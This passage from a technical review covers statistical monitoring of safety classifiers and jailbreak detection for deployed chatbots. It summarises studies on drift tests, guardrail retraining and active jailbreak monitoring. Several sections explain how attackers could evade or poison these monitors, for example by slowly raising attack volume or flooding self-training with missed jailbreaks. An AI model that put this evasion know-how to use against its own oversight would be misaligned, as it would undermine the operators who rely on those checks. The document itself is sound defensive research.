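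Leong tested MMD on 120 streams, using activations from each classifier's second-to-last layer as the embeddings. MMD detected every change in the first window examined, but the test was easy because those windows contained only shifted prompts. On windows without a change, MMD raised a false alarm in 3 of 30 for Llama Guard 3 and in at most 1 of 30 for each of the other three classifiers.

The computation required limits how large the groups can be. Comparing two groups of 100 vectors takes 10,000 similarity calculations, and comparing two groups of a million takes a trillion. Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on at most 1,000 new samples for this reason. They also found, to their surprise, that separate KS tests on each dimension did about as well, even with the much stricter threshold that many simultaneous tests require.

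Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, describe a method that needs less computation in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*. They divide the reference embeddings into clusters, assign each new text to the nearest cluster and compare each cluster's share of the new texts with its share of the reference texts. If the share in a cluster of medical questions rises from 10% to 25%, the operator also learns which kind of text to examine. Sensitivity improved with the number of clusters but levelled off at between 6 and 10. It also depended on the embedding model: Word2Vec, an older model that represents single words, did poorly, while two embedding models from OpenAI did well.

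Two of the three datasets had artificial changes. The third compared Amazon food reviews from 2006 and 2007 with reviews from later years, so its change was natural, although reviews are a poor substitute for prompts to a chat service.

### CUSUM

With a window of 100, each score stops counting once 100 more have arrived, so evidence of a small, lasting change cannot build up. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control, keeps a running total instead:

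S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the new score, measured in standard deviations above the ordinary average. The monitor subtracts a constant allowance, k, at every step. With k = 0.5 and a total of 0, a score of 1.2 raises the total to 0.7. A score of 0.3 then lowers it to 0.5. A score of −1.0 would next take the total to −1.0, so the monitor resets it to 0. This version detects only rises in the scores. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, adds a second total to detect falls.

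On ordinary traffic, z averages 0 and the total tends to fall by 0.5 per prompt, which keeps it near 0. If the average score rises by 1 standard deviation, the total grows by about 0.5 per prompt and reaches h = 5 after about 10 prompts. If the average rises by 0.6 standard deviations, the total grows by about 0.1 per prompt, so reaching h takes about 50 prompts.

Random variation in the scores, which these counts ignore, shortens the second delay considerably. The total cannot fall below 0 however low the scores are, but a run of high scores can push it over 5 early. The last column of the table allows for this variation, using the statistician David Siegmund's standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores.

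| Rise in the average score (standard deviations) | Average change in the total per prompt | Prompts to alarm without random variation | Average prompts to alarm with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | no alarm | about 940 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | no alarm | about 140 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 50 | about 26 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 10 | about 10 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 4 | about 4 |

The average run length is the expected number of samples before an alarm. According to the software company SAS, it should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the rule that k should be half the shift the operator wants to detect. For a given average run length on unchanged data, this choice detects that shift fastest. The common default of k = 0.5 therefore targets a shift of 1 standard deviation.

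The threshold in the first row of the table, h = 5, is too low for a busy service. With a million prompts a day, a false alarm every 940 prompts means more than a thousand false alarms a day. As h rises, false alarms become rarer much faster than delays grow. By the same approximation, h = 15 gives one false alarm in about three weeks at that volume, and a shift of 1 standard deviation takes about 30 prompts to detect instead of 10. But real classifier scores are not normally distributed. Many lie near 0 and a few are very high, so an operator should set h using records of ordinary traffic.

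### Betting tests and repeated checking

An operator who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate once a day for 20 days has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the days are independent. Leong's calibration avoids this problem for streams of the same length as the 50 trial streams, but a deployed monitor may run for months. A betting test limits false alarms however long it runs and however often the operator checks it.

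The test starts with an imaginary wealth W of 1 and bets on every new record that the average has changed:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(x_t − μ₀))

Here μ₀ is the ordinary average and λ_t is the size of the bet. Suppose x is 1 for a flagged prompt and 0 for any other, and the classifier ordinarily flags 10% of prompts. With λ = 2, each flagged prompt multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each unflagged one by 0.8. On unchanged traffic the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%. If the flagged share rises to 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 16% per prompt and passes 20 after about 20 prompts.

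The guarantee depends on choosing each bet before seeing the record it applies to. An intermediate version of Leong's code broke this rule by using the current score to set the bet. In a simulation with a fair coin, that version raised false alarms in 40% of 500-step runs, compared with 0.7% for the corrected code. None of the published results came from the faulty version. The test also requires the true average, μ₀, which an operator can only estimate. In another of Leong's simulations, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average and up to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores.

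A long quiet period before a change slows detection. In the example, the wealth typically shrinks by about 9% per prompt while nothing changes. After 100 quiet prompts it is so low that the rise to 30% takes about 84 prompts to detect instead of 20. Making smaller bets during quiet periods helps, and so does continually starting new tests. Leong's "scan martingale" runs 50 tests at once, each starting one prompt after the last, and raises the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 to allow for their number. The theoretical limit on false alarms then covers only 50 prompts, but in practice false alarms occurred on at most 1% of unchanged streams.

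The scan martingale was much less sensitive than KS on two of the four classifiers. When the mixing rate rose to 20% over 50 prompts, the martingale detected 13% of the changes in Llama Guard 3's scores and 30% of those in ShieldGemma's, while KS detected 97% and 100%.

An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that the plain betting test was better than KS at low mixing rates. Leong has withdrawn the claim because the betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. When both tests used the same 500 scores, KS took 27.5 prompts on average to detect a full change and the betting test took 35.7. A betting test still makes sense for an operator who needs a stated limit on false alarms and can accept a somewhat longer delay.

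### A test on 800 streams

The main experiment in Leong's preprint, first posted in June 2026, tested KS on the scores of four safety classifiers. Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models with 86 million parameters that Leong trained further on labelled prompts. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. There were five kinds of shift:

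- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased;
- harmful prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore;
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts;
- real jailbreaks from public collections;
- harmful prompts with a string of tokens appended by GCG, the automatic search program.

There were 800 runs, covering every combination of 4 classifiers, 5 shifts and 2 window sizes, each with 20 random orderings of the prompts. The first 100 or 200 scores of a stream served as its reference window. Each run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts with no change. Leong counted a "control-validated detection" only if the alarm came at or after the first shifted prompt and there was no alarm on the control stream.

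By this measure the monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 runs the alarm on the shifted stream came before any shifted prompt had arrived, in 45 there was an alarm on the control stream, and 7 runs had both faults. The false alarm rate on control streams was 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard 3, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates are for streams of only 500 prompts, and in a separate test the rate for DeBERTa rose about fivefold on a mixture of ordinary traffic.

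The average detection delay, in prompts, depended on both the classifier and the shift:

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| GCG strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |

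The shortest delays are close to the minimum that the method allows. After 29 shifted prompts, a window of 100 is 29% shifted, so D can be at most about 0.29, apart from chance variation. In one of Leong's DeBERTa experiments with a window of this size, the threshold was 0.292. We would therefore expect a delay of 25 to 35 prompts if nearly every shifted prompt scored higher than the harmless ones. Where delays were longer, the scores probably overlapped. Leong suggests, but did not test, that Llama Guard 3's scores for the Singlish prompts changed too little for a quick alarm.

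The delays of 24 to 94 prompts were measured with a mixing rate that jumped from 0 to 100% at a single prompt. This hardly ever happens in a large service, so the figures are not a sound basis for planning one. When Leong raised the rate gradually, the delay for paraphrases on DeBERTa was 94 prompts for a rise spread over 50 prompts and 210 prompts for a rise spread over 200.

The shifted prompts were also mostly harmful, while the reference prompts were all harmless. A safety classifier should score these two groups differently, so an alarm could mean that the classifier was working correctly. The experiment measures how fast KS detects a constructed change in scores. Leong acknowledges that it does not show that any classifier had become less accurate.

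The results for the long texts show that the alarms had little to do with harm. The program cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 texts the classifiers received only the harmless part. The monitor still achieved a control-validated detection in 143 of 160 runs. In a sample of the paraphrases, 14% to 20% were refusals by GPT-4o rather than paraphrases, but removing the refusals that Leong could identify changed the delays only slightly.

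The study has a single author, and the current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one, including withdrawn results and an error in the code for KS. After fixing that error, Leong reran all 800 streams, and the main result moved only from 86.6% to 86.8%. The main result therefore seems fairly solid for these streams, but the corrections are a reason to be cautious about the smaller experiments, several of which had far fewer runs than planned.

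### Small changes and the size of the window

Leong's test of small changes, one of the reduced experiments, held the mixing rate constant in simulated streams of 5,000 scores and measured the lowest rate that each method detected in at least 80% of streams. The third method, EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average), averages all past scores but gives recent ones more weight.

| Method | Lowest mixing rate detected | Delay at that rate | Delay at a mixing rate of 12% |
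|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts (55% of streams detected) |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

The limit for KS agrees with the algebra above, since a mixing rate of 12% can produce a gap of 0.19 only if chance variation adds to it. CUSUM may detect even lower rates than the table shows, because Leong tried none below 4%. At that rate, only about 37 of the 931 prompts before the alarm are shifted.

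However, the simulation's design favoured CUSUM. Leong drew the shifted scores from a normal distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, rather than from a real classifier. Each method started at the moment of the change, and there were only 20 shifted streams for each mixing rate. Two further runs gave conflicting results on whether CUSUM's false alarm rate stays low on mixed ordinary traffic. The result justifies trying CUSUM, but it isn't strong enough to promise detection at 4%.

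A larger window also helps to detect small changes. For two equal groups of n scores, the 5% threshold for a single KS test is about 1.36 × √(2/n). The threshold is 0.19 for 100 scores, 0.019 for 10,000 and 0.0019 for a million. The lowest mixing rate that KS can reliably detect falls in proportion to the threshold, from about 20% to about 0.2%.

A simple count of flagged prompts can be more sensitive still. If a service with a million daily prompts normally flags 0.4% of them, it averages 4,000 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 63 if prompts are independent. An extra 200 flagged prompts would be more than three standard deviations above the average, yet this is a mixing rate of only 0.02%, a thousand times lower than the 20% that KS needed in the simulation. The 20% figure depends on the simulation's window of 100 prompts, so it doesn't imply that rare attacks are undetectable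 in traffic data.

With a million records, the ordinary difference between a Monday and a Sunday will also be highly statistically significant, so the operator has to compare Mondays with Mondays and still expect alarms from holidays and news events. A daily count can also be a day late, while 931 prompts arrive in about 80 seconds at a million prompts a day. It makes sense to run CUSUM or a short window for sudden changes and daily counts for rare ones. At a service with 500 prompts a day, 931 prompts take nearly two days to arrive, and a daily count lacks the advantage of a large sample.

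A larger reference window also makes changes easier to detect. When Leong compared windows of 100 scores with a reference of 100, KS detected a mixing rate of 30% in 4 of 10 streams. With a reference of 500 scores, the threshold fell from 0.292 to 0.187, and KS detected the same change in all 10. Old records are easy to obtain, so an operator has little reason to use a small reference.

### Attacks that grow slowly

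Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used Llama Guard 3 to test monitors on a gradual increase in harmful content. Each run began with 2,000 items of ordinary traffic. Over the next 19,000 items, the share of examples from one category of harm rose steadily from 0 to 30%. They did ten runs for each of ten categories.

They compared KS on the classifier's scores with their own method, which uses the classifier's activations to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong and raises an alarm when likely errors become more frequent. Both methods detected all 100 attacks. The median share of attack items at the time of the alarm was 13.4% for KS and 11.5% for their method. But their method raised 14 false alarms on 90 clean streams, while KS raised none, so its slightly lower share may come from a looser threshold.

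On this schedule, the share reaches 11.5% after about 7,300 items, when roughly 420 attack items have arrived, and 13.4% after about 8,500, when roughly 570 have. Not all of the attack items were harmful, but neither method would warn an operator before the first harmful answer.

A second experiment showed a danger in updating the reference window. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments, because harmless changes would otherwise set off alarms indefinitely. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series in which one category of attack followed another, and after each successful repair they added the latest category to the reference traffic. Two of the series ended with an attack that raised no alarm, because the reference already contained so much attack material that the new category did not change the counts. An attacker who increases the attack volume slowly enough could have the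 same effect on a rolling reference. Keeping an old, fixed reference beside the rolling one would be a sensible precaution.

These attacks, too, are simulated. Sandoval and Topcu state that they have not tested drift as it arises in live deployment.

### Working out whether a detected change matters

A monitor of scores can miss a harmful change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses fraud detection, points out that fraudsters can design transactions to get legitimate-looking scores. The pattern of fraud then changes while the distribution of scores stays the same.

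The opposite case, a detectable change that does no harm, is probably more common. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. Their tests detected a difference between the two sets. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training images and are more open and centred in the test images. If both sets of sixes came from one distribution, a KS test would find a difference at least this large with a probability of only 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. After checking the classifier's accuracy, the researchers judged the change harmless.

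To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, they trained a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. They then obtained correct labels for the inputs that this classifier most confidently identified as new, and checked how often the original model was right on them. They needed labels for only one in 100 to one in 1,000 inputs. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 new prompts would have to label 100 to 1,000 of them, which a small team could do in a few days. The prompts most confidently identified as new would also show the team what had changed.

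## What a rise in jailbreak attempts shows

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and the prompts it most clearly identifies as new turn out to be jailbreak attempts. The operator then knows what has changed in the traffic, but not whether any of the attempts worked or how many others the detector missed.

Let aⱼ be the number of attempts that use jailbreak j, rⱼ the detector's recall on that jailbreak, and sⱼ the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to an attempt that gets past the detector. If the service blocks every flagged prompt, then

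flagged attempts = Σⱼ aⱼ rⱼ

successful jailbreaks = Σⱼ aⱼ (1 − rⱼ) sⱼ

More attempts raise both sums. A fall in recall lowers the first and raises the second, so the flagged count can drop just as the service becomes less safe. (A real count also includes harmless prompts that the detector flags by mistake, and these can outnumber the attacks when attacks are rare.)

As an example, let the detector's recall be 98% on a known jailbreak and 10% on a new one, and let the model answer half of the attempts that reach it:

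| Day | Attempts | Flagged | Reach the model | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, known jailbreak only | 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 10 |
| Publicity doubles the attempts | 2,000 | 1,960 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 more people arrive with the new jailbreak | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Half of the usual attackers switch to the new jailbreak | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 230 |

The day with the most flags has 20 successful jailbreaks, and the day with the fewest has 230.

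### Why attempts might give early warning

Jailbreaks spread from person to person, so early copies in a log can be a sign that more are coming. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024 and voted on whether they worked. Most were universal jailbreaks, reusable texts with a slot for any harmful request. When one becomes popular, the same text arrives from unrelated accounts with different requests attached. An operator who recognises the text when fifty people have it may be able to block it before it reaches thousands.

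Attackers also repeatedly modify a jailbreak to get past updated defences, according to *Rapid Response*, a 2024 study by Peng, Michael and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. If someone sends 30 versions in an hour and the model refuses the first 29, the log contains 29 warnings before the first success. Some people may also test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before using it for a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues say that whether quick responses can prevent serious misuse depends partly on how often this happens.

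However, these warnings appear only when attackers refine their prompts on the operator's own model. A person who copies the thirtieth version from a forum succeeds on the first try, and someone who develops it on another company's model leaves no failed attempts in this operator's log.

New wording can also show where a detector is out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and ran it on the following nine months. Its confidence in each day's hardest jailbreak declined gradually. If successive versions of a jailbreak score 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8, the falling scores give the operator a useful warning while the detector still catches every version, which a count of flags would not do.

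### Why the flagged count can mislead

A rise in jailbreak attempts may mean only that more people are curious. A popular video about an old jailbreak can lead thousands of viewers to try it on a model that has refused it for a year.

The detector may also be flagging something other than attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a safety classifier, or guardrail, that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. On test prompts that used role-play, mostly from real traffic, the guardrail flagged 97% of the harmful ones and 67% of the harmless ones. On prompts about gambling, it flagged 43% of the harmful ones and 18% of the harmless ones. It was more likely to flag a harmless role-play prompt than a harmful gambling prompt. If role-play games had become popular, flags would have risen sharply even if few of the new prompts were harmful.

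Attacks that the detector misses are not included in the flagged count, and false alarms may not reveal the problem either. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark for Android malware detectors, found that detection worsened sharply as the training data aged, while the false positive rate stayed low and stable. The likely reason is that harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. If jailbreak detectors age in the same way, an operator who judges a detector by complaints from wrongly blocked users will not notice the decline.

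### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues could not test detectors on a provider's own traffic because of privacy restrictions, so they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from public sources, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Reddit, Discord and other sites. JailbreakHub listed 2,674 distinct prompts as jailbreaks, but the researchers relabelled them by hand and found that only about a third were universal. Many of the rest were role-play stories written to get one particular response.

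The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each jailbreak's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for each day, and then drew ten jailbreaks per day. On average, half of the draws simulated novices, who choose jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes. The other half simulated experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast the net votes are rising. If three jailbreaks have 300, 150 and 50 net votes and are gaining 0, 10 and 30 a day, a novice picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an experienced user with probabilities of 0%, 25% and 75%. The researchers then attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak drawn.

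Votes are a reasonable way to reconstruct which jailbreaks were popular, but they measure use only indirectly. Most of the dataset also has a fixed ten attempts a day, so it cannot show whether a rise in attempts precedes any other event. The researchers dated each jailbreak from the day it went viral and ignored its earlier votes, which removes the days when a warning would have been most useful. The dataset therefore tests how well detectors handle changes in wording.

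The changes were slow, but a detector trained on the first month went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks at first to missing 5.5% nine months later. Out of every 1,000 attempts, it would have missed 2 at the start and 55 at the end. An operator who counted flags would have seen them fall from 998 to 945, a drop of about 5%, which is easy to overlook or to mistake for declining interest in jailbreaking.

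### Retraining a detector on its own labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector every week, but people would have to label each week's prompts. To avoid this, Piet and colleagues tried self-training. People labeled only the first month's prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labeled the new prompts as harmful or harmless, and the researchers trained a new detector on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct.

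| Detector | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.1%, last month only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | not given |
| Weekly retraining, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Self-training did as well as training on human labels. It works when each new version of a jailbreak is close to an old one. The detector recognises the new version, trains on its wording and can then detect the next one, which it might otherwise have missed.

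These results cover universal jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message. The study assumes attackers do not know about the detector and do not design prompts to evade it. A determined attacker could change the wording much faster than it changed through voting on JailbreakChat.

### Testing whether a jailbreak works

Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, looks for successful jailbreaks. It does not need labelled attacks, because it relies on the fact that universal jailbreaks make a model answer many different harmful requests.

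The monitor works in three steps:

1. A moderation classifier checks the model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the monitor stops there, which keeps the cost down.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. This was successful in 95% of cases.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests in the empty slot, one at a time, and sends the results to a model. Each request asks for a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

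The third step counts types of harm because a model may ignore the new request and answer the original one again. Ten harmful answers about weapons would count as one type, so the monitor would correctly report that the text did not work for other requests.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the true positive rate, but its tables show that this is the miss rate.) The first step excludes attempts that didn't produce a harmful answer, so the two figures imply that about 85% of attempts succeeded (0.815 / 0.959). The researchers used Mistral-7B, a small model that sometimes answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. On a model that refused 99% of attempts, the same monitor would detect at most 1% of them, which would be correct for an operator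 who wants to count successes.

The continuously retrained detector was better on the jailbreaks in the dataset, but active monitoring was much better on two families of automated attack that were absent from it:

| Unseen attack | Active monitoring | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

These are shares of the attacks that produced harmful answers. The monitor did worse here than on ordinary jailbreaks because the second step often failed when part of the prompt was nonsensical. It still caught about five times as many attacks as the detector, which relied only on wording.

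Active monitoring has its own sources of error. The moderation classifier sometimes flagged harmless answers that contained words such as "wound" or "abuse". The monitor also misses jailbreaks written for one specific request, because they do not work with the other ten. The monitor is therefore better suited to finding suspicious prompts for people to review than to labelling training data automatically.

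### Treating new jailbreaks as anomalies

An operator could also use an anomaly score to choose which prompts a guardrail should learn from. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *AdaptiveGuard* with Transurban, a toll road company whose customer service assistant uses a language model. In their first test, an existing guardrail, Llama Guard, caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. When they disguised the same prompts in three ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

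AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier built on GPT-2. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data, and keeps the smaller distance. If that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training prompts, the prompt triggers an update. The update trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, to preserve what the classifier has already learned.

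Yang and colleagues tested the anomaly detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe. Its recall was 95.5% and its precision 96.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 33 (3.5%) of the ordinary prompts. They then simulated the arrival of each attack type, updating the classifier with one prompt at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for Llama Guard under the same procedure. The slowest attack took 38 updates.

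Both parts of this test were easier than they appear. The training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while several of the attacks wrap a request in a long template, so the detector may have been responding partly to length. The researchers had also trained it to recognise unusual input using 17,176 other jailbreaks. In the learning test, they updated the classifier only with jailbreaks that the anomaly detector had correctly identified, so the update included no unusual but harmless prompts.

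In real traffic, such prompts would trigger updates too. If the system treated every anomaly as an attack, it would learn to block harmless prompts like the Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' test.

Ming and colleagues later retested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's guardrail. On four, AdaptiveGuard's detector marked only 20% to 60% of the prompts as anomalous. It detected nothing unusual in the other two, false claims about which country a place belongs to and dangerous safety advice, so it never started to learn about them. These prompts have ordinary wording, and only their content is harmful. Ming and colleagues were comparing AdaptiveGuard with their own system, but one would expect this failure from a detector that learns only from anomalies.

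### Learning from the first few examples

An operator may need very few examples of a new jailbreak to block it. Peng and colleagues tested this on six attack strategies and three models. They gave each defence one successful example of each strategy, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example with different harmful requests. The best defence was a safety classifier fine-tuned on these variations and harmless prompts.

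This reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. Across both types of attack, about 12% succeeded after fine-tuning on the original examples alone, compared with 1.3% after fine-tuning with the full set of variations. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

The experiment began after the operator had found the example. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify a successful jailbreak from the model's answer after the user has received it. Their method therefore requires monitoring for successful jailbreaks, and some attacks will succeed before the operator can respond. They consider it most suitable when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious harm. It cannot prevent that harm if a single answer is enough to cause it.

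Ming and colleagues describe a similar system in commercial use. Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat and collects at least 30 examples. Several language models then use these examples to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts. The system checks the prompts, retrains the guardrail and tests it on the new threat and old ones. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

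Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, and most of the test prompts came from the company's own traffic, but the guardrail also did well on reproductions of three published attacks.

The deployment is better evidence of quick repair than of early warning. Ming and colleagues report that each round responded to a threat that the guardrail had already missed in customer traffic. The team considered automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so it relied on customers' reports, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums to find them. The 16 to 24 hours start when the team confirms the threat, so they exclude the time the attack worked before anyone noticed it.

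### When a detector's own labels mislead it

Human confirmation slows the process, but it protects against a weakness of self-training. Suppose 1,000 very similar prompts from a new attack arrive in one week, and the detector recognises only 100 of them. The other 900 go into the next training set labelled as harmless, and the new detector will probably miss nearly all such prompts. If the detector had recognised 900, only 100 would be mislabelled, and the new detector would probably flag nearly all such prompts.

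Self-training can therefore do harm when new attacks appear suddenly. Piet and colleagues' detector caught only 10% of one unseen attack and 14% of the other, so retraining it on its own labels would probably have made it worse at detecting them, though the researchers did not test this. Retraining more often would not help, because each round would add more wrong labels.

Too little initial data can cause the same problem more gradually. When people labelled only the first week of prompts, the retrained detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, recall depended on who supplied the later labels and how often the researchers retrained:

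| Retraining | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

A detector that was never retrained also reached 95.5%, so retraining every two months on the detector's own labels gained nothing. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between retraining on human labels and retraining on the detector's own is probably real.

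Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about, to save money, also proved risky. With a full month of initial labels and a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when the researchers kept only the most uncertain half of each week's data. Uncertain prompts contain the most new information, but the detector is also most likely to label them wrongly, so a person's time is best spent labeling them.

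An attacker can exploit self-training. After finding a jailbreak that the detector misses, the attacker can send it thousands of times from many accounts, so that it enters the training data labeled as harmless. Sandoval and Topcu's simulated attacks contaminated a reference window in a similar way. The attacker can also put ordinary homework questions inside a known jailbreak, so that the detector labels them harmful and later blocks real students. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to make such manipulation difficult. A precaution that takes less work is to keep a fixed set of confirmed jailbreaks and harmless prompts and reject any retrained detector that does worse on it.

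### Telling a new attack from a known one

An alarm may also mean that attackers have returned to an old jailbreak that the operator can already block. The drift tests in the previous section cannot distinguish this from a new attack, because both change the distribution of scores. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, Persist-3, that is meant to raise an alarm only if no known attack explains the recent prompts.

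For each new prompt, the test estimates what share of past prompts from a known attack were at least as far from that attack's average as the new prompt is. A share of 0.5 is ordinary, while a share of 0.01 is evidence that the prompt didn't come from that attack. The test takes −log of each share, which gives about 0.7 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, and averages the values over the latest ten prompts. It repeats this for every known attack and keeps the lowest average.

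If the averages are 0.9 for attack A and 4.6 for attack B, A explains the prompts well. If they are 3.8 and 4.6, neither explains them. The test raises an alarm when the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. When one attack replaces another, the old prompts stop affecting the result after 12 new ones have arrived.

Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen attacks, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Qian and colleagues also added each version to two existing jailbreak detectors and sent every prompt after an alarm to stricter review. This stopped a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded.

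These gains are useful, but the test starts from a stream of attack prompts. An operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, and any new attack the detector missed would not reach the test. Persist-3 can also raise a false alarm when prompts from two known attacks are mixed together, because neither attack accounts for all ten prompts. A busy service would probably have to run the test separately for each account or group of similar prompts.

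### Reading the flagged count

An operator can narrow down the cause of a change by checking the model's answers as well as the prompts. Answers to unflagged prompts are particularly important because those prompts include the attacks that the detector misses.

| Flagged attempts | Possible cause | Measurement that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | More people are trying a known jailbreak that the model refuses | Share of attempts with harmful answers, or the answers to blocked prompts in an isolated copy of the model |
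| Rise | A new jailbreak is spreading, and the detector catches part of it | Search for near-copies among unflagged prompts, and test the jailbreak with other harmful requests |
| Rise | Harmless prompts resemble attacks | Human labels for a random sample of flagged prompts |
| Rise | The operator has installed a stricter detector | Old prompts rescored with the new detector |
| Fall | Attackers have lost interest | Harmful answers to unflagged prompts, which should not increase |
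| Fall | Attackers have switched to a jailbreak that the detector misses | Harmful answers to unflagged prompts, which should increase if the jailbreak works |
| Fall | Retraining has taught the detector that an attack is harmless | Confirmed jailbreaks rescored with the old and new detectors |
| No change | Attempts and recall are both stable | Human labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged prompts |
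| No change | A new jailbreak is replacing an old one within the flagged group | Share of flagged prompts that use each jailbreak |
| No change | The detector misses a new attack completely | Harmful answers to unflagged prompts, and reports from users and security researchers |

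## Measuring the model directly with fixed prompts and labelled samples

Checking both prompts and answers in a live log still doesn't show whether the model has changed. A higher refusal rate may come from different prompts or from a change in how the model answers them. For example, if a chat model refuses 11% of medical requests and 1% of other requests, its overall refusal rate will rise when medical requests make up a larger share of traffic, even if the model hasn't changed.

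| Situation | Share of medical requests | Medical requests refused | Other requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| More medical requests | 20% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Stricter model | 10% | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| Stricter model, fewer medical requests | 5% | 21% | 1% | 2% |

In the second row, refusals rise from 2% to 3% although the model treats every request as it did before. In the last row, the model refuses medical requests almost twice as often, but the overall rate stays the same.

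Separate refusal rates for each subject would distinguish these four cases. But the medical requests may also have changed, say from questions about headaches to questions about fatal doses, and dividing them further leaves fewer records in each group. It is more reliable to send the model the same prompts repeatedly. This holds x constant, so a lasting difference in the answers has to come from a change in p(y | x).

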